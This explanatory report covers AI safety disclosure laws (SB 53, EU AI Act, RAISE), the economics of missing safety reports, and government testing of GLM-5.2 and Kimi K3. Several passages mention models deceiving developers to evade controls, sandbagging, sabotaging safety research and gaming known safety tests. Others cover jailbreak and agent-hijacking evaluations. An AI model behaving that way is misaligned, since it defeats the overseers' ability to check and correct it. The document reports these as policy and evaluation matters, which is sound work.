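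A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, although they too must publish a basic report. The statute also doesn't define a single violation, so it is unclear whether a report published three weeks late counts as one violation or several.

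Earlier drafts of the bill were stricter. According to the committee's analysis, legislators responded to opponents by dropping the independent audits planned for 2030 and lowering the maximum penalty from $10 million. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and made the assessments of internal use confidential.

### Three releases under SB 53

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and offers it to students as a "preview". This counts as deployment under SB 53, which defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The full report is therefore due that day. Google's defence that Gemini 2.5 Pro was only a preview would fail under this definition if the model was above the computing threshold. The company would not have to publish a report if it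 only used the model internally or gave it to partners mainly so that they could evaluate it.

Computing power used in later training counts towards the threshold. If a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 2 × 10^25 for fine-tuning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which makes the model a frontier model. If the original model was already above the threshold, the developer must publish a new report only when the modification is "substantial", and the developer's framework must describe how the company decides this.

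The law's text alone doesn't settle, for example, whether GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released two months after the law took effect, counts as a modification of GPT-5.4 Thinking. If Pro has the same trained parameters and only uses more computing power at run time, OpenAI could argue that it had not modified the model. But the statute defines an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system", which could include the software around the parameters.

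**An open-weight model from abroad.** SB 53 has no exemption for open-weight models or for foreign developers. Its definition of deployment fits a public download very well, since anyone can copy and modify the model. The computing threshold is the larger obstacle. A common estimate of the operations needed for a model's main training run is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters active for each token and *D* is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A Chinese model with 40 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens would need about 7.2 × 10^24 operations, or 7% of the threshold. Its developer could release it without any report under SB 53, however capable it was.

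If the model were above the threshold, a start-up with less than $500 million in revenue would have to publish only the basic report, and would face no penalty under the clause if it didn't. A subsidiary of a company like Alibaba would count as large because of its parent's revenue. California would still have to file a civil suit against a company that might have no office or assets in the state.

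Outsiders usually can't see how much computing power a developer used, so they may not know whether a missing report is illegal. Legislators anticipated this problem and required the state's Department of Technology, which must recommend changes every year from January 2027, to consider whether people other than the developer can verify that the definitions are met.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires much more testing and reporting to officials than publication. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can also designate models trained with less computation. Providers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft, and report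 serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. The rules apply to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based.

These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's power under the Act to fine providers took effect a year later. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €600 million, several hundred times California's maximum for one violation. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

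The Act also requires technical documentation, which providers must give to the AI Office on request but don't have to publish. Providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, but readers can learn very little about dangerous capabilities from it.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply. A signatory to its safety chapter sends the AI Office a full report on each model with systemic risk by the time it puts the model on the market. A signatory acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it provides an interim report. Signatories have to publish only a summary of the full report, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

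A developer can therefore file a complete safety report with regulators in Brussels and publish none of it on its website without breaching the Code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole Code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, but it still has to comply with the Act.

### New York, Illinois and the White House accord

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, all frontier developers must publish a basic report by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, and large developers must include more information. The Act applies to models that are developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so being based abroad doesn't alone exempt a developer. The Act defines its geographic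 reach more clearly than SB 53 does, but this doesn't make foreign companies easier to fine.

Large developers must also register with a new state office, DIGIT, through a portal the state opened on November 10, 2026. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) says they must send the office a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. They must report a critical incident within 72 hours of establishing that one happened, or of learning facts that make it reasonable to believe one did. The maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to the blog Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), and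 California has a similar exemption.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. The Paypers describes its requirements as similar to California's, with added independent audits of whether developers comply. The audits are annual and begin in 2028, according to *United States*, an overview by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. An auditor with access to internal records could check whether a company ran the tests its report describes, which readers of the report usually can't do.

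There is no equivalent federal law. Tam notes that several bipartisan bills in Congress would require audits, incident reports or evaluations before deployment, but none has passed. Anthropic has privately shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft would require developers to test for serious risks, publish reports on new models and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. It would also override some state laws on the same subjects.

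The federal government has favoured voluntary measures instead. On September 29, 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Those measures could improve testing, but none commits the companies to publishing a report with each model, which makes the accord weaker than the 2023 commitments in that respect.

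### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 concerned a model released with a system card. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and treated it as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Within days the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had broken the framework and therefore the law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the arguments.

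When a model has high cyber capabilities, the framework calls for safeguards meant to stop it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI didn't appear to have put these in place before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), which it said the model lacked. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's system card.

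The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI could not show the model lacked such autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. OpenAI admitted it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests, which its internal experts had reviewed. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

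SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but the statute has no such exception for breaking a framework, so OpenAI's good faith may matter less on that charge. A court would have to decide what the framework meant, and possibly whether the explanation in the system card changed it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

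The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and no official finding on the dispute appears to have become public since. In November 2026 the Attorney General sued OpenAI over a separate matter, the attack on Hugging Face. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53.

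OpenAI published a detailed report on GPT-5.3-Codex on time and still faced a serious claim that it had broken the law. The Midas Project could make that claim because it could compare the system card with OpenAI's framework. It would have had much less evidence if OpenAI had published neither document.

### How the California law is working

ARI, an advocacy group, predicted this kind of dispute in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). It complained that the law had no systematic way to verify compliance and would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

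A year later, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to putting the law into practice. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as an attempt to produce evidence for later policy by having companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while officials check the claims. They support this approach but consider basic choices unsettled, including which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort information about incidents. They also conclude that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and better information on serious incidents. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic and another has joined the state office that receives the incident reports, so they know the subject well but are not all disinterested.

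The Hugging Face attack exposed the gap in incident reporting. It triggered no disclosure duty, and OpenAI revealed it voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Three of the four kinds of critical incident in California's AI law require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. In August 2026, OpenAI asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation.

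California has begun to add the verification that ARI found missing. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that in September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent audits, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. In November his administration published recommendations that go much further. The state would set minimum safety standards and require developers to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. The state might also assign auditors to developers. A METR employee had told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies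 that give them access.

These changes would mainly strengthen the duties to test and to report to an authority. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, auditors would give regulators their unredacted findings, but the recommendations have no legal force until legislators act. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after he takes office in January 2027. The state's first annual summary of critical incidents is also due that month. It will be anonymous and aggregated, so readers may learn how many incidents officials reviewed but not which models were involved.

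### Should disclosure be compulsory?

California's legislators argued in SB 53 that voluntary reporting had become good practice but was too inconsistent to protect the public. The cases from 2025 support them. Under a voluntary system, developers with bad results have the most to gain from not publishing them, and developers that report their failures invite criticism that less open rivals avoid. A legal duty to report reduces that disadvantage and gives employees and officials a definite rule to enforce. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

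Cost is the most common practical objection. SB 53 adds little for a company that already writes a system card, because the same document can satisfy the law. Testing costs far more than publishing, so a developer that has never tested its models would face a real expense. Different deadlines and audit rules in three states also add legal work. California responded by setting thresholds that exempt most developers, but legislators acknowledged in the statute that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks too.

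Developers also worry about exposing trade secrets. In December 2025 xAI sued California over AB 2013, a separate law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. xAI argues that the law forces companies to disclose proprietary datasets, according to Mondaq's *California's GenAI Data Training Compliance Law AB 2013*. The objection is weaker against SB 53, which requires developers to publish risk findings rather than what went into a model, and allows redactions.

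The constitutional objection is harder to dismiss, because the First Amendment limits the US government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertising if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Courts are much stricter when a law compels opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they defined and policed categories such as hate speech and extremism.

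Most of the basic report that SB 53 requires is plainly factual, as are test scores, but a summary of catastrophic risk is closer to a judgement. A company that considers such risks science fiction could object that the state has chosen the topic and forced it into a controversy. California could reply that the developer sets its own thresholds, reports on its own product and never has to call it dangerous. That reply seems strong for test results and weaker for overall conclusions, though this is only a guess without a ruling on SB 53. A law that required only scores on specified tests would be easier to defend, but readers would lose the developer's explanation of what the scores mean.

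Binding a company to its own framework may also encourage it to write a vaguer one. OpenAI got into difficulty over GPT-5.3-Codex because its framework contained a rule specific enough for outsiders to quote. To avoid this, other companies might promise only "appropriate" safeguards, which would make them easier to find compliant and harder to check. Minimum standards set by the state, as California's November recommendations propose, would limit how vague a framework could be.

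## What can be inferred from a missing report

When a law requires a report, outsiders can treat a missing one as a possible violation. Otherwise, they have to judge for themselves what its absence means. People often reason that a company with good test results would have published them. In the early 1980s, economists studying when sellers reveal the quality of their goods made this argument precise. They concluded that buyers should assume the worst about a seller who discloses nothing, but this conclusion depends on conditions that AI developers often don't meet.

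### The argument from silence

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a hypothetical monopolist selling boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller can leave the box unlabelled but can't lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, they conclude that a box without a label is empty. The seller expects this, so he puts the true number on every box.

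Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of several facts about a product. If the buyer assumes that anything concealed is very unfavourable, the salesman does best by concealing nothing. Where there are several sellers, the best discloses to stand out from the rest, the second best then has the same reason to disclose, and so on until only the worst is silent. Economists call this process "unravelling".

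For an AI model, the argument runs as follows:

1. A developer with good safety results gains by publishing them.
2. Publishing costs the developer very little.
3. Readers know that the developer ran tests.
4. Therefore, a developer that publishes nothing has bad results.

If readers don't know whether a developer ran tests, they can conclude only that the developer has either bad results or no results. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a survey of this research, lists eight assumptions behind unravelling and calls them "often strong". The three premises above cover the assumptions most open to doubt here.

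### Whether good results pay

Grossman's seller gains from disclosure because buyers pay more for more apples. Business customers care about some safety results, such as how well a model resists prompt injection. But the worst harms would fall mostly on people who aren't customers, such as the patients of a hospital that criminals attack with a model's help. A company choosing a coding assistant may pay nothing extra for evidence that the model can't help someone grow a virus, so the reward for publishing that evidence has to come mainly from officials, journalists, investors and potential employees.

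Even buyers who care about quality may fail to penalise sellers who withhold information. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes an experiment in which one player had private information and could reveal it to another. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the uninformed players weren't suspicious enough when information was withheld, unless they got repeated feedback. People choosing an AI model get very little feedback of this kind, because serious misuse is rare and they may never learn which test would have predicted it. Dranove and Jin note that restaurants usually didn't disclose their hygiene reports until regulation forced them to, and that patients may stubbornly believe their own hospital is above average.

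It may also be unclear which results are good. A high score on a hacking test can attract security companies and alarm regulators. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) discusses why firms in general may prefer to say nothing when they are unsure what their audience wants. Even a favourable result can hurt the company that publishes it by drawing attention to a danger that the whole industry shares. Dranove and Jin use this to explain why no cigarette maker wanted to publicise the long-term harm of smoking, even if its own cigarettes were less harmful than others.

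### What publishing costs

If disclosure has a cost, unravelling stops before it reaches the worst seller. Suppose product quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, buyers pay $1 per point, and disclosure costs $10. Buyers pay a silent seller according to the average quality of all silent sellers. If a seller with a quality of 20 discloses, it makes $20 minus the $10 cost. If it stays silent along with every seller below it, the group's average quality is 10, so it also makes $10. Every seller below 20 therefore stays silent. If disclosure costs $25, every seller below 50 stays silent, so silence is still a bad sign, but a silent seller may be close to average.

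Writing up existing results takes an AI developer little work compared with running the tests, but that work comes just before a launch, when staff are busiest. Publication can also reveal secrets and create legal exposure. The Midas Project based its case against OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex largely on documents that OpenAI had published. Dranove and Jin give another reason not to publish, which is that a seller with good results today may worry about having to disclose worse ones later. If a developer publishes a report with every release, a later missing report looks much more suspicious.

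Concern about revealing sensitive information is a better explanation for a missing detail than for a missing report, since a developer can redact sensitive passages and publish the rest.

### Whether readers know about the tests

In Grossman's model, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it wouldn't affect their firm's future earnings. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* sets out one explanation, which is that some sellers have no information and can't prove that they have none. Buyers then can't assume that every silent seller is hiding something, so sellers with bad news can stay silent and pass for sellers with no news.

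Suppose that 75 of 100 developers test their models, and outsiders can't tell which ones. Test results are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and outsiders judge each silent developer by the average of all silent ones. Developers with results below about 33 then stay silent. There are 25 of them, with an average of about 17. The 25 untested models would have averaged 50 if tested, so the average for the whole silent group is about 33. A developer with a result of 30 therefore looks better if it stays silent, and one with a result of 40 looks better if it publishes. Half of the silent developers are hiding bad results, and the rest have no results to publish.

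If 96 of the 100 developers run tests, the cut-off falls to about 17, and 16 of the 20 silent developers are hiding bad results. Silence therefore becomes more damaging as outsiders become more certain that tests exist. The example assumes that untested models are as good on average as tested ones, which is generous because developers can use tests to find and fix problems.

A developer can remove some of the doubt by telling the public that it ran tests, as an adviser to xAI did for Grok 4. Grossman would largely discount such a statement. He contrasts a diamond's weight, which a buyer can easily check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to check. If readers do believe the statement, it may backfire, because they can no longer attribute the missing results to a lack of testing.

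A legal duty to publish can discourage testing. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that a seller would avoid testing only if disclosure was mandatory. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect a silent seller of hiding a bad result, so the seller may as well test and publish. When the law makes sellers publish everything they know, buyers infer that a silent seller doesn't know its product's quality, which looks much better than a bad result. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose all the findings. A duty to publish therefore works better alongside a duty to test. California's SB 53 imposes a duty to test only through a developer's own framework.

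### Which developers fit the argument

| Premise | Large laboratory | Small developer | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good results pay | Mostly true for flagship models, which officials, customers and journalists examine | Weak, because few people would notice a report | Weak, because most users pay nothing and popular models are no better documented |
| Publishing is cheap | True of the writing, less true of secrets and legal exposure | Less true, because the work takes up much of a small team's time | Mostly true, though a developer can't fix a published weakness in copies that people have already downloaded |
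| Readers know about tests | Often true, because of safety frameworks and outside evaluators | Rarely true | Rarely true, with some exceptions |

The argument is therefore strongest for a large laboratory's flagship model. When a small developer publishes no report, that is better evidence that it did little testing than that it is hiding a terrible result. Open-weight developers may be large or small, and Google and Alibaba release open-weight models too, so the last column is more about how a model is released than about what kind of company releases it.

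Even the leading developers publish little evidence about their open-weight models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) examined one model from each of the ten developers with the most downloads. Six came with some documentation of how the developer selected or filtered the training data, though for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 this was only one to three sentences. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with tests of tampering, such as retraining the model to cause harm. Since the other nine developers reported no such tests, another developer's silence about tampering is very weak evidence about that developer in particular.

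*Apertus 1.5* (2026) says that the developers of Apertus, a multilingual open-weight model, made and tested versions of each candidate model with the trained refusals removed, and gave outside evaluators access. The developers provide the report on their manual review to anyone who asks for it, so a person who only searched the web might wrongly conclude that it didn't exist.

### How far silence should change a belief

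Readers can estimate how much silence matters by asking how often the developer would publish after adequate testing and how often it would publish otherwise. If the prior belief that testing was adequate is *P*, and the two publication rates are *a* and *b*, then the belief after seeing no report is

*P*(1 − *a*) / [*P*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *P*)(1 − *b*)]

The table covers 100 releases by each of three invented developers and assumes a reader who is initially 70% confident that testing was adequate. The first developer publishes a report 90% of the time when testing was adequate and 20% of the time when it wasn't. The second developer's rates are 30% and 10%, and the third's are 90% and 80%.

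| | Usually publishes after adequate testing | Seldom publishes | Publishes almost regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequately tested, no report | 7 of 70 | 49 of 70 | 7 of 70 |
| Not adequately tested, no report | 24 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Belief in adequate testing if there is no report | 7/31, or 23% | 49/76, or 64% | 7/13, or 54% |
| Belief in adequate testing if there is a report | 63/69, or 91% | 21/24, or 88% | 63/87, or 72% |

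A missing report from the first developer lowers the belief from 70% to 23%, but one from the second lowers it only to 64%. A missing report is usually stronger evidence when the developer normally publishes. The third developer is an exception. It publishes even more often than the first, but whether it publishes depends very little on its testing, so neither its reports nor their absence is very informative.

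Outsiders can count a developer's past reports, but they can't observe the two rates separately. They should at least compare similar releases. OpenAI's Pro versions had lacked their own system cards since at least o3-pro, so the missing card for GPT-5.4 Pro was weaker evidence than a missing card for a new flagship would be. A rule that applies regardless of the results, like the one OpenAI cited for GPT-4.1, also weakens the inference if the company follows it.

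The same reasoning applies to a missing detail. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that seven developers disclosed the thresholds at which they consider a risk unacceptable. None published detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model, so a company that omits them is doing the same as the others.

The inference also depends on how long the report has been missing. Suppose that the first developer publishes by release day 60% of the time after adequate testing and 10% of the time otherwise, and that these rates reach 90% and 20% only after three months. A missing report then lowers the probability that testing was adequate from 70% to 51% on release day, and to 23% after three months. Someone deciding on release day whether to use the model would be wrong to assume that an unpublished report will never appear.

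### Four separate conclusions

When a developer releases a model without publishing a safety report, critics may say that the public can't verify the model's safety, that the developer broke a norm, that it didn't test the model, or that the model is dangerous. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

A missing report is almost enough to show that the public can't verify the developer's safety case. To confirm this, a critic only has to search properly and ask the developer. This holds even if the model was tested privately. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers reviews that outside evaluators carry out inside a company. If nobody publishes anything about such a review, outsiders can't judge its scope, quality or conclusions, and the developer faces no public pressure to address serious concerns. But developers may be more willing to allow a private review, so a developer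 that publishes nothing may have had more outside scrutiny than the public realises. It may also have reported to a regulator in confidence.

To show that a developer broke a norm, a critic needs to identify a pledge, law or established practice that covers the release, and the relevant dates. The test results are irrelevant. Al-Sibai reports that Boaz Barak made this kind of argument about Grok 4 when he named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek as companies that customarily publish safety documentation. A small company that has signed no pledge and falls below the legal thresholds may have broken no norm, even if it should have published a report.

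The claim that a developer didn't test its model is much harder to prove. Silence can make it likely, as it did for the first developer in the table, but proof would require internal records, accounts from employees or the developer's own admission. One genuine set of results from before the release would disprove it. Al-Sibai wrote that it was impossible to say whether xAI had tested Grok 4 before release, and that this didn't matter much without a model card. That is reasonable for a customer choosing a model that day, but whether xAI ran tests matters more to anyone who wants the problem fixed, because publishing a report wouldn't make up for missing tests.

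To show that a model is dangerous, a critic needs evidence about the model itself, including what it can do, how easily people can get around its safeguards, and who can use it. An untested model may be harmless because it is weak, while a thoroughly tested one, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, may still be dangerous without its safeguards.

A missing report may greatly reduce a reader's confidence that a model was adequately tested but have little effect on the estimated chance that it is dangerous. Suppose that 5% of adequately tested models are dangerous after release, compared with 10% of other models. If a reader is 70% confident that a model was adequately tested, the chance that it is dangerous is 6.5%. If the missing report lowers that confidence to 23%, the chance rises only to about 9%. This calculation leaves out the possibility that the developer withheld results because they were bad,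 which would raise the chance further.

### What a published report proves

A published report shows what specific claims the developer made and when, and others can compare those claims with the model and later events. It is also some evidence of testing, as the bottom row of the table shows, but it doesn't prove that the model is safe.

Developers choose what to include in a safety report. Milgrom's argument for full disclosure assumes that the buyer can, in effect, verify the salesman's claim to have reported everything he knows. Readers of a safety report usually can't. Milgrom also found that when a buyer can take in only a limited number of facts, the salesman reports the most favourable ones. Suppose a developer runs 20 tests with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 and publishes the best five. Those five will average about 86, while all 20 average about 50. Milgrom's buyer corrects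 for this by assuming that every unreported fact is no better than the worst reported one. A reader who doesn't know how many tests the developer ran can't make that correction.

Researchers call the tendency to leave unwelcome results unpublished the file-drawer problem. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends that reports cover any limits on publication and any unreported tests of earlier versions. It also suggests a way to commit to a set of tests without revealing them. Before testing, the developer writes down its plan and publishes a hash, a short code computed from the text. Anyone who later sees the plan can use the hash to confirm that the developer hasn't changed it. An auditor could then check whether results are missing from the report, but not whether the planned tests were any good.

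Developers can also work towards the measure instead of safety. Dranove and Jin report that public scorecards for hospitals encouraged some providers to avoid the sickest patients, whose deaths would have lowered their scores. They add that when a product has several kinds of quality, compulsory disclosure of one may lead firms to neglect the others. An AI developer could similarly train its model to refuse the kinds of request that appear in well-known tests and do little about the rest. Chae and colleagues use "safetywashing" for disclosures that create an appearance of safety without improving safety much. They think selective disclosure becomes harder to sustain when a developer's model card, usage policy and licence all have to agree. Comparing the three documents would expose contradictions, but not a bad result that the developer left out of all of them.

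Outside checks help to varying degrees. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and they can rule out significant deception only at the highest. Brundage and colleagues describe the first level as the best that current practice achieves and consider the top two not yet feasible, so even a report with an outside evaluator's name on it depends partly on the developer's honesty.

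Results that embarrass a developer are easier to believe because the developer had little reason to invent them. OpenAI's admission that the GPT-6.2 models resisted jailbreaks less well than their predecessor is therefore more credible than a claim of improvement would have been. But a developer might admit a small weakness to make the rest of its report more convincing.

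## Testing an undocumented model from outside

Anyone who can use a released model can test it, so outsiders can learn about its safety even when the developer publishes little. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on June 16, 2026, but published no results of its own on cyberattacks, safeguards or resistance to agent hijacking (prompt injection aimed at agents). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then tested the model in all three areas. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated July 8, describes its methods in enough detail to show how such a test works.

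### How an outside test works

A tester first has to decide which version of the model to test and how to access it. Open-weight models circulate in several versions, and hosting companies may add filters or compress the parameters to save money. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers. It chose a compressed version because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its users. CAISI warned that tests through Z.ai's service or another host might give different results, especially on safeguards. A tester of a closed model has to use the developer's service and should at least record the model's name, the date and the settings, since the developer can change the model without notice.

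The choice of risks and tasks can change how strong a model's safeguards appear. CAISI wrote 30 cyber requests with a clearly malicious purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added a publicly known jailbreak. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, without an openly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 also refused none of the nonprofit SaferAI's tasks in offensive cybersecurity and dual-use biology (biology that can serve both research and weapons), according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

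Testers also need to be clear about what a task measures. CAISI's biology questions measured whether GLM-5.2 answered and in how much detail, which shows how willing it was to help. They did not measure whether the answers were correct, so the results don't show how much help the model could give.

The tester should run the same tests, under the same conditions, on models that already have safety documentation, rather than rely on those models' published scores. CAISI notes that its own scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, software and token budgets. Using more than one test of each skill also helps. When CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, the model scored higher than OpenAI's gpt-oss on one cyber test (50.5% to 42.2%) and lower on another (40.0% to 49.5%).

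Private tests are especially useful for checking a developer's claims, because contamination is much less likely to inflate the scores. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. On the public SWE-bench Verified, CAISI measured 75.3% for GLM-5.2 and 87.1% for Opus 4.8. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 trailed by more, scoring 41.7% to Opus 4.8's 60.7%.

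Safeguards on the comparison models can interfere with testing. SaferAI couldn't finish its cyber test on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently. CAISI avoided this in its capability tests by using versions of the American models without their external filters, but most outsiders can't get those versions. Other testers can compare what the public can get from two models, but may not be able to compare the models' underlying capabilities.

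The tester then has to check the elicitation. CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores, on science questions and competition mathematics, to rule out errors in its set-up. It also found that scores on its mathematics tests were 5% to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommended. Matching a developer's scores shows that the model is running properly, but not that the tester drew out its best performance in cybersecurity, where Z.ai had published no score to match.

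Finally, the tester should report how uncertain the results are. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on software, with a margin of 0.9 points. Two weeks later, CAISI published a comparison of GLM-5.2 with another model, in which GLM-5.2 scored 24% on the same test. Neither document explains the difference. The margin covers chance variation within one set-up, and changing the software or settings can easily shift a score by more.

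### The government test of Kimi K3

Moonshot made Kimi K3 available on July 16, 2026, with the weights due by July 27. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23. They tested the model using ExploitBench and a simulated attack on a company's network.

ExploitBench contains 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each one, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for intermediate steps, such as making the program crash or reading its memory. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but it never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target. The most capable models achieved this on an average of 20 of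 the 41 vulnerabilities.

The simulated attack, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The agencies gave each model ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack once, while the two most reliable models completed it six and seven times.

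Ten attempts are too few to measure these completion rates well. An exact 95% interval for one success in ten runs from the rate at which one or more successes would have only a 2.5% chance to the rate at which one or fewer would:

1 − (1 − *p*)^10 = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.3%

(1 − *p*)^10 + 10*p*(1 − *p*)^9 = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 45%

| Completed attempts | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
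| 1 in 10 (Kimi K3) | 10% | 0.3% to 45% |
| 6 in 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| 7 in 10 | 70% | 35% to 93% |

Kimi K3's true success rate could therefore be anywhere from less than 1 in 300 to almost 1 in 2, so the results don't show that it is one-seventh as reliable as the best model. The intervals for one and seven successes overlap between 35% and 45%, but this doesn't mean the two models are equally reliable. If they were, a gap this large would arise only about 2% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples. For one success against six, it would arise about 6% of the time. Both figures somewhat overstate the evidence for a difference, because the models compared with Kimi K3 were chosen as the best performers among several American models.

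The average number of steps is better evidence that Kimi K3 was behind, because it includes failed attempts. One genuine success is enough to show that Kimi K3 can complete the attack. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone tells it to and gives it a foothold inside. They also noted that the exercise was easier than a real attack because the network had no defenders, setting off alerts carried no penalty, and the designers had built in a path to the goal.

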